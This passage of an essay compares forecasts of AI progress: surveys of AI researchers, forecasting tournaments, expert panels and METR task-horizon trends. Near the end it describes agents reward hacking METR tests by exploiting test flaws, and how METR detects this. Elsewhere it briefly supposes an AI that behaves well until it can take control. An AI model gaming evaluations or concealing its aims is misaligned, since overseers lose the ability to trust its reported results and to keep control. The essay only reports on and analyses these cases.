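At 25 years, everyone beat both rules. The proliferation specialists distinguished what would happen from what wouldn't almost as well at 25 years as at five. Accuracy fell much faster for forecasts about borders, and specialists had no advantage there. Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy further, most of all at 25 years.

### Why high discrimination is easier here

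A near-perfect AUC such as 0.97 is easier to reach when most of the countries on a list were never likely to change. Of the 21 entries on the 1988 list, 3 later went nuclear and 18 did not. A forecaster might be unable to tell India, Pakistan and North Korea from Iran and Iraq, but give a lower probability to the other 16 entries, such as Sweden and Brazil. He would rank each country that went nuclear above 16 of the 18 that did not, and have an even chance on the other two. His AUC would be (16 + 1)/18, or 0.94. Adding 20 more countries like Norway to the list would raise it to 0.97 without any improvement in his knowledge.

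The specialists ruled out unlikely countries such as Sweden and also distinguished among the more plausible ones. On average, they gave India, Pakistan and North Korea probabilities of going nuclear between 71 and 75 percent over 25 years, compared with 52 percent for Iran and 37 percent for Iraq. The generalists' averages for these five countries were between 46 and 54 percent. Tetlock and colleagues also tried several definitions of a hard case, the narrowest of which covered only the countries that went nuclear, and the specialists kept their advantage under every definition.

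A more serious weakness is that the scores for all these forecasts depend on very few events. The five-year AUC of 0.98 depends on one event, Pakistan's tests in 1998. The 11 specialists of 1997 had given it an average probability of 58 percent. If Pakistan had waited until 2003, the five-year forecasts would have had no event to score. Even at 25 years, only three countries went nuclear, so a few political decisions could have changed the results considerably.

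High discrimination also doesn't prevent false alarms. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a government acting whenever a specialist's five-year forecast reached 30 percent would catch 82 percent of cases, with a false alarm rate of 4 percent. But because non-events far outnumbered events, these rates correspond to about 9 correct warnings and 11 false ones. The specialists' five-year Brier score was no better than that of always predicting no change, and the generalists' was slightly worse. The usefulness of such warnings depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

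### The commentators' explanations

The three commentators, all political scientists, each offered reasons why expertise helped with forecasts about nuclear weapons. In *What is predictable?*, Daniel Treisman suggested that whether expertise helps depends on what he calls causal regularity. Generalists can also predict outcomes with very regular causes, and nobody can predict outcomes whose causes differ in every case, so expertise helps with those in between. Building a bomb requires definite technical steps and a government that wants one, while borders change for many unrelated reasons.

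Poast emphasised technical knowledge in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*. Generalists can follow the news about a weapons programme but misread its progress, and they tend to underestimate how hard it is to build a bomb. Border disputes are more common and take less technical knowledge to understand.

Solingen (2024), in *Nuclear cascades or more of the same?*, proposed that generalists had relied too heavily on the theory that states will want their own nuclear weapons if they can't trust their protectors. This would lead the generalists to overestimate the risk of proliferation in Japan, Taiwan, Saudi Arabia and other countries with dangerous neighbours. Tetlock and colleagues checked eight such countries and found that the generalists had given higher probabilities than the specialists for six, though often by only a few points.

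One forecaster's notes from 1997 are an example of reasoning that worked. The forecaster thought that many states could build a nuclear bomb but that powerful forces deterred them, that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers, and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away from having a bomb. North Korea tested one nine years later. Tetlock and colleagues chose this example knowing the outcome, so it is weak evidence on its own, but they say the specialists' forecasts as a group fit the same reasoning.

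Poast also questioned whether yes-or-no forecasts are the right ones to score. In 1990 John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale war, assuming that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, and Poast concludes that the forecast was quite accurate. That is too generous, because a conditional forecast is untested if its condition is never met. Forecasts of what a superintelligence would do are also conditional, and nobody can score them before someone builds one. In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues agreed that officials would learn more from how sanctions would change Iran's chances of getting a bomb than from a single probability. They admitted that it has been hard to make such conditional forecasts both relevant and rigorous.

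### Nuclear war as an unprecedented event

In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nobody had done so since 1945, so this question is more like one about superintelligence than the questions about borders are. The proliferation specialists gave, on average, 5 percent for the next 10 years and 11 percent for the next 25, while the generalists gave 13 and 18 percent. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better.

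Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a nuclear war between 1997 and 2007 would have reversed this result, giving the specialists a Brier score of 0.85 and the generalists 0.73. They warn that an unexpected catastrophe will always discredit the best forecasters if they had thought it less likely than others did. The absence of a war is also weak evidence about how large the risk was. Even if the risk was 5 percent a year, the chance of getting through 25 years without a war was about 28 percent.

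For such risks, Tetlock and colleagues prefer a logarithmic score, which penalises near-certainty more heavily when it is wrong. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gave 1 percent to an event that happened scores 0.98, while one who gave it 10 percent scores 0.81, which is not much better. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 2.3, so the first penalty is twice the second. The logarithmic score gives forecasters a reason to take small risks seriously, but it can't be used to determine whether the risk was really 1 percent or 10. Tetlock later helped run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants forecast catastrophes directly.

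### From slow changes to a fast one

Tetlock and colleagues extended their accuracy curves beyond 25 years and estimated that proliferation specialists forecasting a century ahead would still beat a constant forecast of 50 percent. That standard is easy to meet, since always predicting no change also beats it as long as fewer than a quarter of the countries change.

Nuclear proliferation was predictable decades ahead partly because several countries had already built nuclear weapons. Specialists knew what building them required and could check which other countries had the materials, engineers and motive. Forecasting the first superintelligence is more like forecasting in 1930, before the discovery of nuclear fission, whether anyone would ever build an atomic bomb.

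Some questions about AI do resemble questions about proliferation. Once one developer has built a certain kind of system, others can estimate the chips, money and staff needed to copy it. Specialists might therefore be able to rank countries or companies by how likely they are to have such a system in ten years. The ranking would help predict who will hold power if the transition is slow, but it would help much less if the first developer's system improved so quickly that the others never caught up.

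The study contains no evidence about fast transitions, because Tetlock and colleagues chose outcomes that change in only 5 to 25 percent of cases over 25 years. They expect accuracy to fall faster when the rate of change suddenly rises, and suspect this could hurt the best forecasters most. If the risk of an event stays constant, a 20 percent chance over five years implies 36 percent over ten and 67 percent over 25. The proliferation specialists' forecasts came closest to this pattern, which helped them while the risk stayed fairly steady. In an intelligence explosion, however, each advance would raise the chance of the next, so a forecaster who assumed a constant rate would expect change too late.

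## Surveys and forecasting panels on AI

Researchers can ask many people for dates and probabilities under a fixed definition of superintelligence, though nobody can yet score such long-range forecasts the way Tetlock scored forecasts about nuclear weapons. Asking this way avoids two faults of the public predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied. The people who made those predictions had chosen to speak up, and they often meant different events by the same words.

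### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run the longest series of such surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 survey, which went to 1,634 authors from two leading machine learning conferences and received 352 replies, a response rate of 21 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which went to authors from six publication venues and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent.

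AI Impacts published the newest survey results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the researchers had answered the questions in December 2024. The fullest press account, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that the organisers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 percent. After removing people they had invited by mistake, they analysed 1,580 replies.

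The main question in each survey is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another question is when every occupation will be fully automatable. The table gives the year by which the respondents as a group put the chance at 50 percent.

| Survey | Replies analysed | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
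|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

These years come from averages. For the 2016 survey, the researchers averaged respondents' probabilities for each future year and found the year when the average reached 50 percent. Such a date can hide a lot of disagreement. If one respondent is certain that the machines will arrive in 2035 and another is certain that they won't arrive before 2100, the average reaches 50 percent in 2035. The averages themselves also span many years. In Grace and colleagues' results from 2023, the average probability that machines could do every task reached 10 percent by 2027 but 50 percent only by 2047.

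Between 2016 and 2024, the wait that surveyed researchers predicted for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years to 18. If researchers always named the same interval out of habit, the wait would have stayed constant, so the decline is evidence that they respond to something besides habit. But the wait fell by 27 years in only eight, so by the later groups' estimates, the earlier groups expected AI much too late. Most of the change in the predicted date came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when it moved 12 years earlier.

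All three changes in the series were towards earlier dates. Someone who expects new evidence to move her estimate earlier should move it now. Three changes are too few to prove that researchers systematically react too slowly, and a separate survey from 2019 does not clearly show the same trend. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, newly contacted researchers gave 2060, almost the same as in 2016, but another comparison with the 2016 survey showed the date moving later, from 2062 to 2076. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that the 2019 survey reworded many questions, including the definition of the machines, so its dates are not fully comparable with the rest of the series.

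### Every task or every occupation

The largest differences in the table are between its two date columns. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in the latest survey it was 56 years later.

According to Portfolio, the organisers don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and question wording may explain part of it. One guess is that people think of what computers can do when asked about "every task", but of judges, nurses and priests when asked about "every occupation". The gap is nearly three times as large as the total shift in the first date since 2016. The same survey can therefore be cited as forecasting that machines will surpass people within 18 years of the answers, or only after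 most of today's adults have died.

Neither date quite fits an intelligence explosion, which requires machines to automate AI research but not other work such as nursing. AI Impacts also asked when the occupation of AI researcher would be automatable. Respondents skipped this question most often, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, but 90 percent of those who saw it answered.

AI Impacts asks some questions in several wordings because its early surveys showed that wording affects the answers. For dates, some respondents name the year by which an event reaches a given probability, while others give the probability that it happens by a given year. Each respondent also gets one of three randomly assigned versions of a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" (people losing control of their future for good). The median answers to these versions were 5 or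 10 percent in 2023, so wording affected them much less than it affected the dates.

In the 2024 survey, the median for the general version rose from 5 to 10 percent. This doubling may reflect only a small change in opinion, because people usually answer in round numbers, and when they are almost evenly split between two of them, a few people can shift the median from one to the other. Across the three versions, 51 percent of respondents gave an answer of at least 10 percent. If 2 percent of the sample had answered below 10 percent instead, the median would have been below 10 percent too. The mean for the general version changed much less, from 16.2 to 18.3 percent.

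### Who answers

The organisers of the 2024 survey invited nearly 20,000 people, and about 10 percent responded. About 760 of them gave a risk of at least 10 percent. The people who responded might be unusual, and the opinions of those who did not are unknown.

AI Impacts has several reasons to think that its results are not due to worried researchers being more likely to take part. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and organisers paid people to take part. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few left when they saw the questions about extinction. The best check uses respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have joined because they feared AI, yet their median risk estimate was also 5 percent.

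That check is good evidence that activists didn't dominate the survey, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate. The median answer from people who have barely thought about a subject is a good estimate only of what such people believe, and careful thinkers may have given the same median because neither group had much evidence.

For dates, a different bias may matter more. Researchers at the leading AI companies, who see the newest systems first, now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list, so the survey probably underrepresents them. They may have better information, but their dates may also have the same selection bias as those of AGI researchers.

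### How fast the transition would be

Surveys provide less information about how fast the transition would be than about when it would happen. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013. The experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after high-level machine intelligence, which is compatible with Vinge's month or two but also with a transition that takes decades. They put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at about one in three.

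Interviews reveal more of the reasoning behind forecasts. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants described a path on which AI first speeds up programming while people check the work, and later carries out whole research cycles on its own. They were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as a natural result of automated research, although some disliked the term. They differed greatly over when it would happen and how quickly. Many expected companies to keep their most capable models for internal use. If they are right, forecasters who follow only public models might not learn that the transition had begun until some time later.

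Researchers disagree even about whether AI that helps to build better versions of itself with little human help already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), on a Romanian technology site, reports a small October 2026 poll in which the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers about such AI. About 26 percent said it already exists, 21 percent expected it within two years, and 35 percent thought it would take 3 to 25 years. With so few respondents, the first figure could easily be off by eight or nine points. People who disagree about whether something has already happened must be using different definitions or different evidence, and averaging their dates won't resolve those differences.

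### Specialists against superforecasters

Survey respondents gain nothing from being right. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to change this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast dangers from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half were specialists in these risks and the rest were superforecasters.

The participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion over about four months. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This gave participants a reason to explain their views to people who disagreed instead of repeating them.

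The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 2.1 percent, according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). According to a machine-written summary on the Longterm Wiki, the specialists' median for extinction was 3 percent, about eight times the superforecasters' figure, and the two groups hardly converged.

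The two groups probably failed to converge because they had different basic expectations, such as how often warnings of unprecedented disaster come true, and an argument about AI does little to change those. Both groups had time, incentives and access to the same arguments, and four months should have been long enough for either to point out an important fact the other had overlooked.

The incentives for accuracy were also weakest for the most serious outcome, human extinction. The institute could reward accurate forecasts on questions that resolved within a few years. But if humans went extinct, no one would be left to receive a reward for predicting it, and forecasters who had given it a low probability would face no consequences for being wrong.

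### What the resolved questions show

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes by mid-2025. These included questions about renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and AI. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters performed about equally well overall.

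Both groups underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and the specialists 8.6 percent, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. On this question, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the specialists' is 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of even odds would have scored.

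The specialists had still given the result 3.7 times as much probability. Someone who had trusted both groups equally and judged them only by this question should now be about 79 percent confident that the specialists understand AI progress better. The pattern extends beyond mathematics. Across the AI outcomes that occurred, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent and specialists 24.6 percent, according to the Longterm Wiki summary.

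Those averages are easy to misread because they cover only events that happened. If a forecaster gives 10 percent to each of ten events and one occurs, she is perfectly calibrated, but her average probability for the events that occurred is 10 percent, which looks poor. A group that gave higher probabilities to everything would look better by this measure even if it knew no more. A fair assessment of the groups also has to include the advances they expected that did not happen.

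Forecasters may have gotten several of the AI questions wrong for the same reason, which is that they underestimated the general pace of progress. The old technology forecasts also shared an assumption.

Underestimating AI progress matters for forecasting when an intelligence explosion might happen. Superforecasters had beaten others at forecasting world politics, where little usually changes within a year, and a habit of expecting little change would have made their AI forecasts for 2022 to 2025 less accurate. The resolved questions are a reason to give specialists more weight on the next few years of AI progress, and to expect faster progress than either specialists or superforecasters did.

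Forecasts about AI winning a gold medal in a mathematics contest give little reason to prefer the specialists' 3 percent estimate for extinction to the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. The risk of extinction depends not only on how capable AI becomes, but also on what goals the systems have, whether people can control them, and how governments and companies respond. A question about a mathematics contest doesn't test judgement about those other factors, so a forecaster who expected the gold medal too late could still be right that people will keep advanced AI under control.

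### The expert panel of 2026

In November 2025, the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year project in which it surveys the same people about AI roughly once a month. The panel began with 339 experts, including heavily cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy experts (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public.

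The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers survey answers from April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercially available system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The institute asked respondents how likely it is that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and in what year if they do.

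The median expert gave 80 percent. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, and their median year was 2047.

People often shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", but that leaves out the other 20 percent. Multiplying the figures gives about a 20 percent chance by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. The chance would pass one half in about 2057. (This is only approximate, because the median for one question need not come from the same people as the median for another.)

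The panel's date is also hard to reconcile with AI Impacts' surveys. AI Impacts asked about *every* task, including physical ones, and required machines to be cheaper than people. The panel's AGI doesn't have to do physical work and can cost five times as much as a person, so it should arrive sooner. Yet the panel, answering more than a year later, gave a date eight years after the one AI Impacts' respondents gave for the harder achievement. The two groups had different members and answered different questions, so nobody can say how much of the gap is due to wording.

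A forecast of what a panel will agree on can differ from a forecast of the event itself. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks the panel will take two years to agree that it has arrived should answer 2037. The requirement of commercial availability would delay the date further if companies keep their best systems to themselves. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out a mistake in how it presented a question about such a later judgement, and the institute corrected it. Another critic, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey*, objected that one question offered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 but no "none of these" option, so anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario had to choose it anyway.

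The panel's short-range forecasts are easier to check. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best AI system had a task horizon of 1.5 hours at 80 percent success, meaning that in METR's tests it completed four in five software tasks that take a skilled person that long. The median expert expected the best horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whose horizon of 3.1 hours already exceeded the public's forecast.

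The experts' figure could still have turned out exactly right if progress had stopped soon after this, but their longer forecast looks more doubtful. The median expert gave an even chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the public 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes fewer than one and a half doublings. For the experts' date to be right, the horizon would have to double only about once every three years. It had already doubled within three weeks of the survey's opening, when a single model was added.

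The panel has come to expect larger effects from AI. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the same 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important they expected AI to be in 2040 on a ten-point scale of technologies, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters were more sceptical at first, but their average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

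### Forecasts that anyone can change

Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, can revise their predictions at any time, so its forecasts can change with the news much faster than a yearly survey's. In July 2026, the site listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", each based on predictions from 1,800 to 1,900 people. The second date is about 17 years earlier than the expert panel's median from that spring.

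Each Metaculus question has its own criteria, and users choose which questions to answer. Those who choose to forecast AGI may expect it sooner than other people do. But they can update their forecasts within hours of a new model's release, while the latest AI Impacts survey predates all the models of 2025 and 2026.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compares forecasts from five groups and finds that every group shortened its estimates in recent years. It concludes that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion, but that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some prominent forecasters have since moved their dates earlier again, in November 2026, after METR published a report on the pace of research at Anthropic.

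All five groups saw the same models released and could read one another's forecasts, so the agreement among their shifts is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had moved independently.

### Whether the probabilities mean anything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because they lack a reference class (a set of similar past cases), a tested model and a record of success on comparable questions. They first made this argument in 2024 and republished it in AI as Normal Technology in 2026 under the title *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*.

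An engineer forecasting floods can count how often a river has flooded in the past century, use a model of rainfall and drainage that has correctly predicted other floods, and compare her earlier forecasts with what happened. Forecasters of AI risk have no record of other civilisations that built superintelligence. They can choose a substitute, but their estimate then depends on which one they choose. The risk looks tiny if they group AI with new technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, and large if they group it with encounters between a species and a much more capable one.

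Narayanan and Kapoor object that a number looks like the output of a method when it may be only a guess. They don't oppose forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation that reasonable people could accept, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10 percent isn't enough. This argument is persuasive when applied to burdensome restrictions. It is weaker against light precautions, such as requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, because a government could justify these without settling on any number.

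AI Impacts makes two replies. The first is that the surveys disproved an earlier claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, however accurate the individual answers are. The second is that every policy, including doing nothing, depends on a guess about the future, so it's better to know what many informed people think than to rely on the unspoken guess of whoever is in charge. AI Impacts still warns against treating the numbers as highly reliable forecasts, so its view of their reliability is closer to its critics' than the dispute suggests.

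The second reply is right that officials have to guess, but it doesn't show that they need the surveys' numbers. Suppose a measure would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. With eight billion people alive, it would save about 3 million lives in expectation if the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is right, and about 24 million if the specialists' 3 percent is. Either number would justify a great deal of effort, so the groups' disagreement would hardly matter for this decision. It would matter whether the true figure might be 0.0038 percent. But checking a forecast as low as 0.38 percent takes hundreds of comparable forecasts, of which about one in 263 should come true, and there are none.

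The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but she draws a stronger conclusion from the disagreement, telling readers of The Irish Times that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". Disagreement shows that somebody is badly wrong, but not that everybody is. The specialists and generalists in Tetlock's study disagreed about nuclear proliferation, and the specialists turned out to know more. People can't find out in the same way who knows more about extinction.

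Agreement among forecasts does not establish that they are accurate. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models AI Impacts' extinction question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. For AI researchers in 2023, that range was 0 to 70 percent. The models agreed more closely than the researchers, but about 18 percent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks their answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written.

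Forecasters can build a track record by predicting smaller disasters. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of AI causing losses that range from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. People can score the forecasts of smaller losses against what happens. This helps with forecasting the largest losses only if they have similar causes. Accidents and fraud may show a rising trend, but a system that behaves well until it can take control would cause no smaller disasters to learn from beforehand.

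In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical of the danger, searched for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds the most. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. To move a sceptic to 20 percent, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. A new benchmark record is much weaker evidence than that, since both groups can accept that AI is improving quickly and still disagree about whether people will be able to control it.

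## Extrapolated trends and scenarios compared with events

Forecasters who disagree about extinction can still agree on a measurement of how fast AI is improving. Extending the measured trend by a fixed rule makes the forecast easy to repeat and, later, to check. Researchers have tested such rules most thoroughly on the costs of ordinary technologies.

### Costs that fall at a steady rate

In 2013, Béla Nagy and colleagues compared several rules for how the cost of a technology falls. One was a general version of Moore's law, in which the cost falls by the same percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, in which the cost falls by the same percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) describes the two laws as roughly tied for first place, while *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes a finding that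 puts Wright's law slightly ahead.

A near tie is expected, because both laws predict the same costs if production grows by a steady percentage each year. Their predictions differ only when that growth rate changes. AI progress could likewise depend on time or on the total research effort so far. Data from years when effort grew steadily can't distinguish between these possibilities, but they would give very different forecasts if machines suddenly multiplied the effort.

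Farmer and Lafond tested the yearly rule on 53 technologies whose costs had clearly fallen, chosen from a set of 66 that included transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and beer. For each one, they pretended to be in some past year, estimated the trend from the five latest yearly changes, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

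Their simplest model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed average amount (the drift) plus a random shock. The next change starts from wherever the shock left the cost, so nothing pulls the cost back to the old line. A forecaster who has seen m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead should expect a squared error of about

τ + τ²/m

where one unit is the square of a typical yearly shock. The first term comes from future shocks, which add up over τ years. The second comes from misjudging the drift. A mistake about the yearly rate repeats every year, so its effect grows in proportion to τ and its square in proportion to τ². More past data shrinks the second term but not the first.

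With m = 6, the formula gives about 1.17 for one year ahead and 26.7 for ten. The square roots are 1.1 and 5.2, so the typical error is nearly five times as large at ten years as at one. Unlimited past data would reduce the ten-year square root only to 3.2. If the forecaster must also estimate the size of the shocks from the same six changes, the square roots rise to 1.4 and 6.7. Farmer and Lafond's actual squared errors were about twice as large again, because good years tend to follow good years, but they grew with the forecast range much as the formula predicts.

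The cost of solar modules, for example, fell by about 10 percent a year, with typical shocks of about 15 percent. Ten years at that rate would leave the cost at 37 percent of its starting level, and an error of 5.2 shocks in either direction gives a range from 17 to 80 percent. That range is wide, but all of it is below the starting cost.

The test slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole history to decide which ones were improving, and a forecaster in 1970 couldn't have done that. The 13 technologies they left out include nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They also found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks, which suggests that extrapolating a fast trend in AI would produce larger errors.

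### Jumps above the trend

Some of the cost trends changed direction or pace, but Farmer and Lafond found that such breaks were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. Other measures of technology have moved more abruptly. For *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Grace searched 37 trends for sudden jumps and measured each jump by how many years the old trend would have taken to get as far. Ten events each brought more than a century of progress at once, and another five each brought between ten and a hundred years.

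One of the trends is the speed at which a military payload could cross the Atlantic. In the collection by AI Impacts (2015), the bomber that made the first non-stop flight in 1919, at 106 knots, represented a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. The R-7 missile of 1957, at about 10,000 knots, represented a jump of about 500 years. Nobody could have predicted the aeroplane from a graph of ship speeds, although someone who followed aviation could have expected the jump.

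The finding that about a quarter of the trends jumped by a century can't be generalized to all technological trends, because the researchers were looking for jumps and AI Impacts had promised bounties to people who sent in examples. Counting in years of past progress can also mislead when the past progress was fast. If a measure doubles every four months, a thousandfold improvement overnight equals only a little over three years of past progress, too few for Grace's list. An advance in AI could therefore matter enormously without being a large jump by this standard.

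### METR's task horizons

The best-known trend in AI is the growth of METR's task horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. An AI agent tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates a task's length to the agent's chance of success, and the 50 percent horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 percent.

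The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The human testers know nothing about the project beforehand, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Somebody familiar with the project might need much less time.

GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) had one of 50 minutes, according to an online review of METR's original study, *review measuring ai ability to complete long software tasks*. That is between ten and eleven doublings in six years, or about one every seven months. METR's update of January 2026 gave a doubling time of 196 days for the full series but only 89 days for models since 2024. At those rates, the horizon would grow 3.6-fold or 17-fold in a year. In March 2026 METR corrected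 a statistical mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. This is at most a third of a doubling, so it moves a forecast by only one or two months.

The two growth rates give different dates for when AI will complete a task that takes a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. The early version of Claude Mythos that METR added in May 2026 had a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 requires about seven doublings. Counting from spring 2026, that would take 1.7 years at the fast rate, until around the end of 2027, or 3.7 years at the slow rate, until around the start of 2030.

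Dividing the second term of the error formula by the first gives τ/m, the ratio of squared error from uncertainty about the rate to squared error from future shocks. The forecast from the fast rate uses two years of data and extends 1.7 years ahead, so its ratio is about 85 percent. The forecast from the slow rate uses seven years of data, and its ratio is about 53 percent. Farmer and Lafond also found that longer histories gave better forecasts, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested. Both results favour the slow rate, unless AI development has changed so much that the years before 2024 are no longer a guide.

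Growth in AI time horizons may have sped up, partly for temporary reasons. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post on the January update, puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year. It predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of computing spending. Developers could increase that share quickly while it was small, which they can't keep doing once it is most of the budget.

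### Reliability, cheating and long tasks

A 50 percent success rate is too low for most work. At 80 percent, the same version of Mythos had a horizon of 3.1 hours. Reaching a working year from there would take 9.3 doublings, or between 2.3 and 5 years. For work that nobody checks, even 80 percent is low. If the curve through the 50 and 80 percent horizons also held at higher reliability, the 99 percent horizon would be about four minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more short tasks.

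Agents sometimes get credit by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find such runs, and human reviewers decide how to score them. If an agent appears to succeed in half of its runs on 16-hour tasks, but one in five of those successes is a cheat, its honest success rate is 40 percent. Assuming the curve relating success to task length keeps the same slope, the agent's 50 percent horizon falls from 16 hours to about 10. This delays the forecast date for a horizon of one working year by two to five months. Some agents that cheat could have done the task honestly, so counting every cheat as a failure can underestimate the horizon.

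The shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. In the original study, human testers ran out of time after eight hours, so METR used other estimates for longer tasks. A forecast about 2,000-hour tasks therefore extends the trend to work 125 times as long as METR could measure reliably. Such work may also differ in kind, because a person who spends a year on a project usually has to decide along the way what is worth doing, and no automatic test can score that.

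METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. The new measurements were published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. A working year is 5.6 doublings from a 40-hour week, so at that rate AI would be able to finish year-long tasks in about 20 months, in the middle of 2028, between the two earlier dates.

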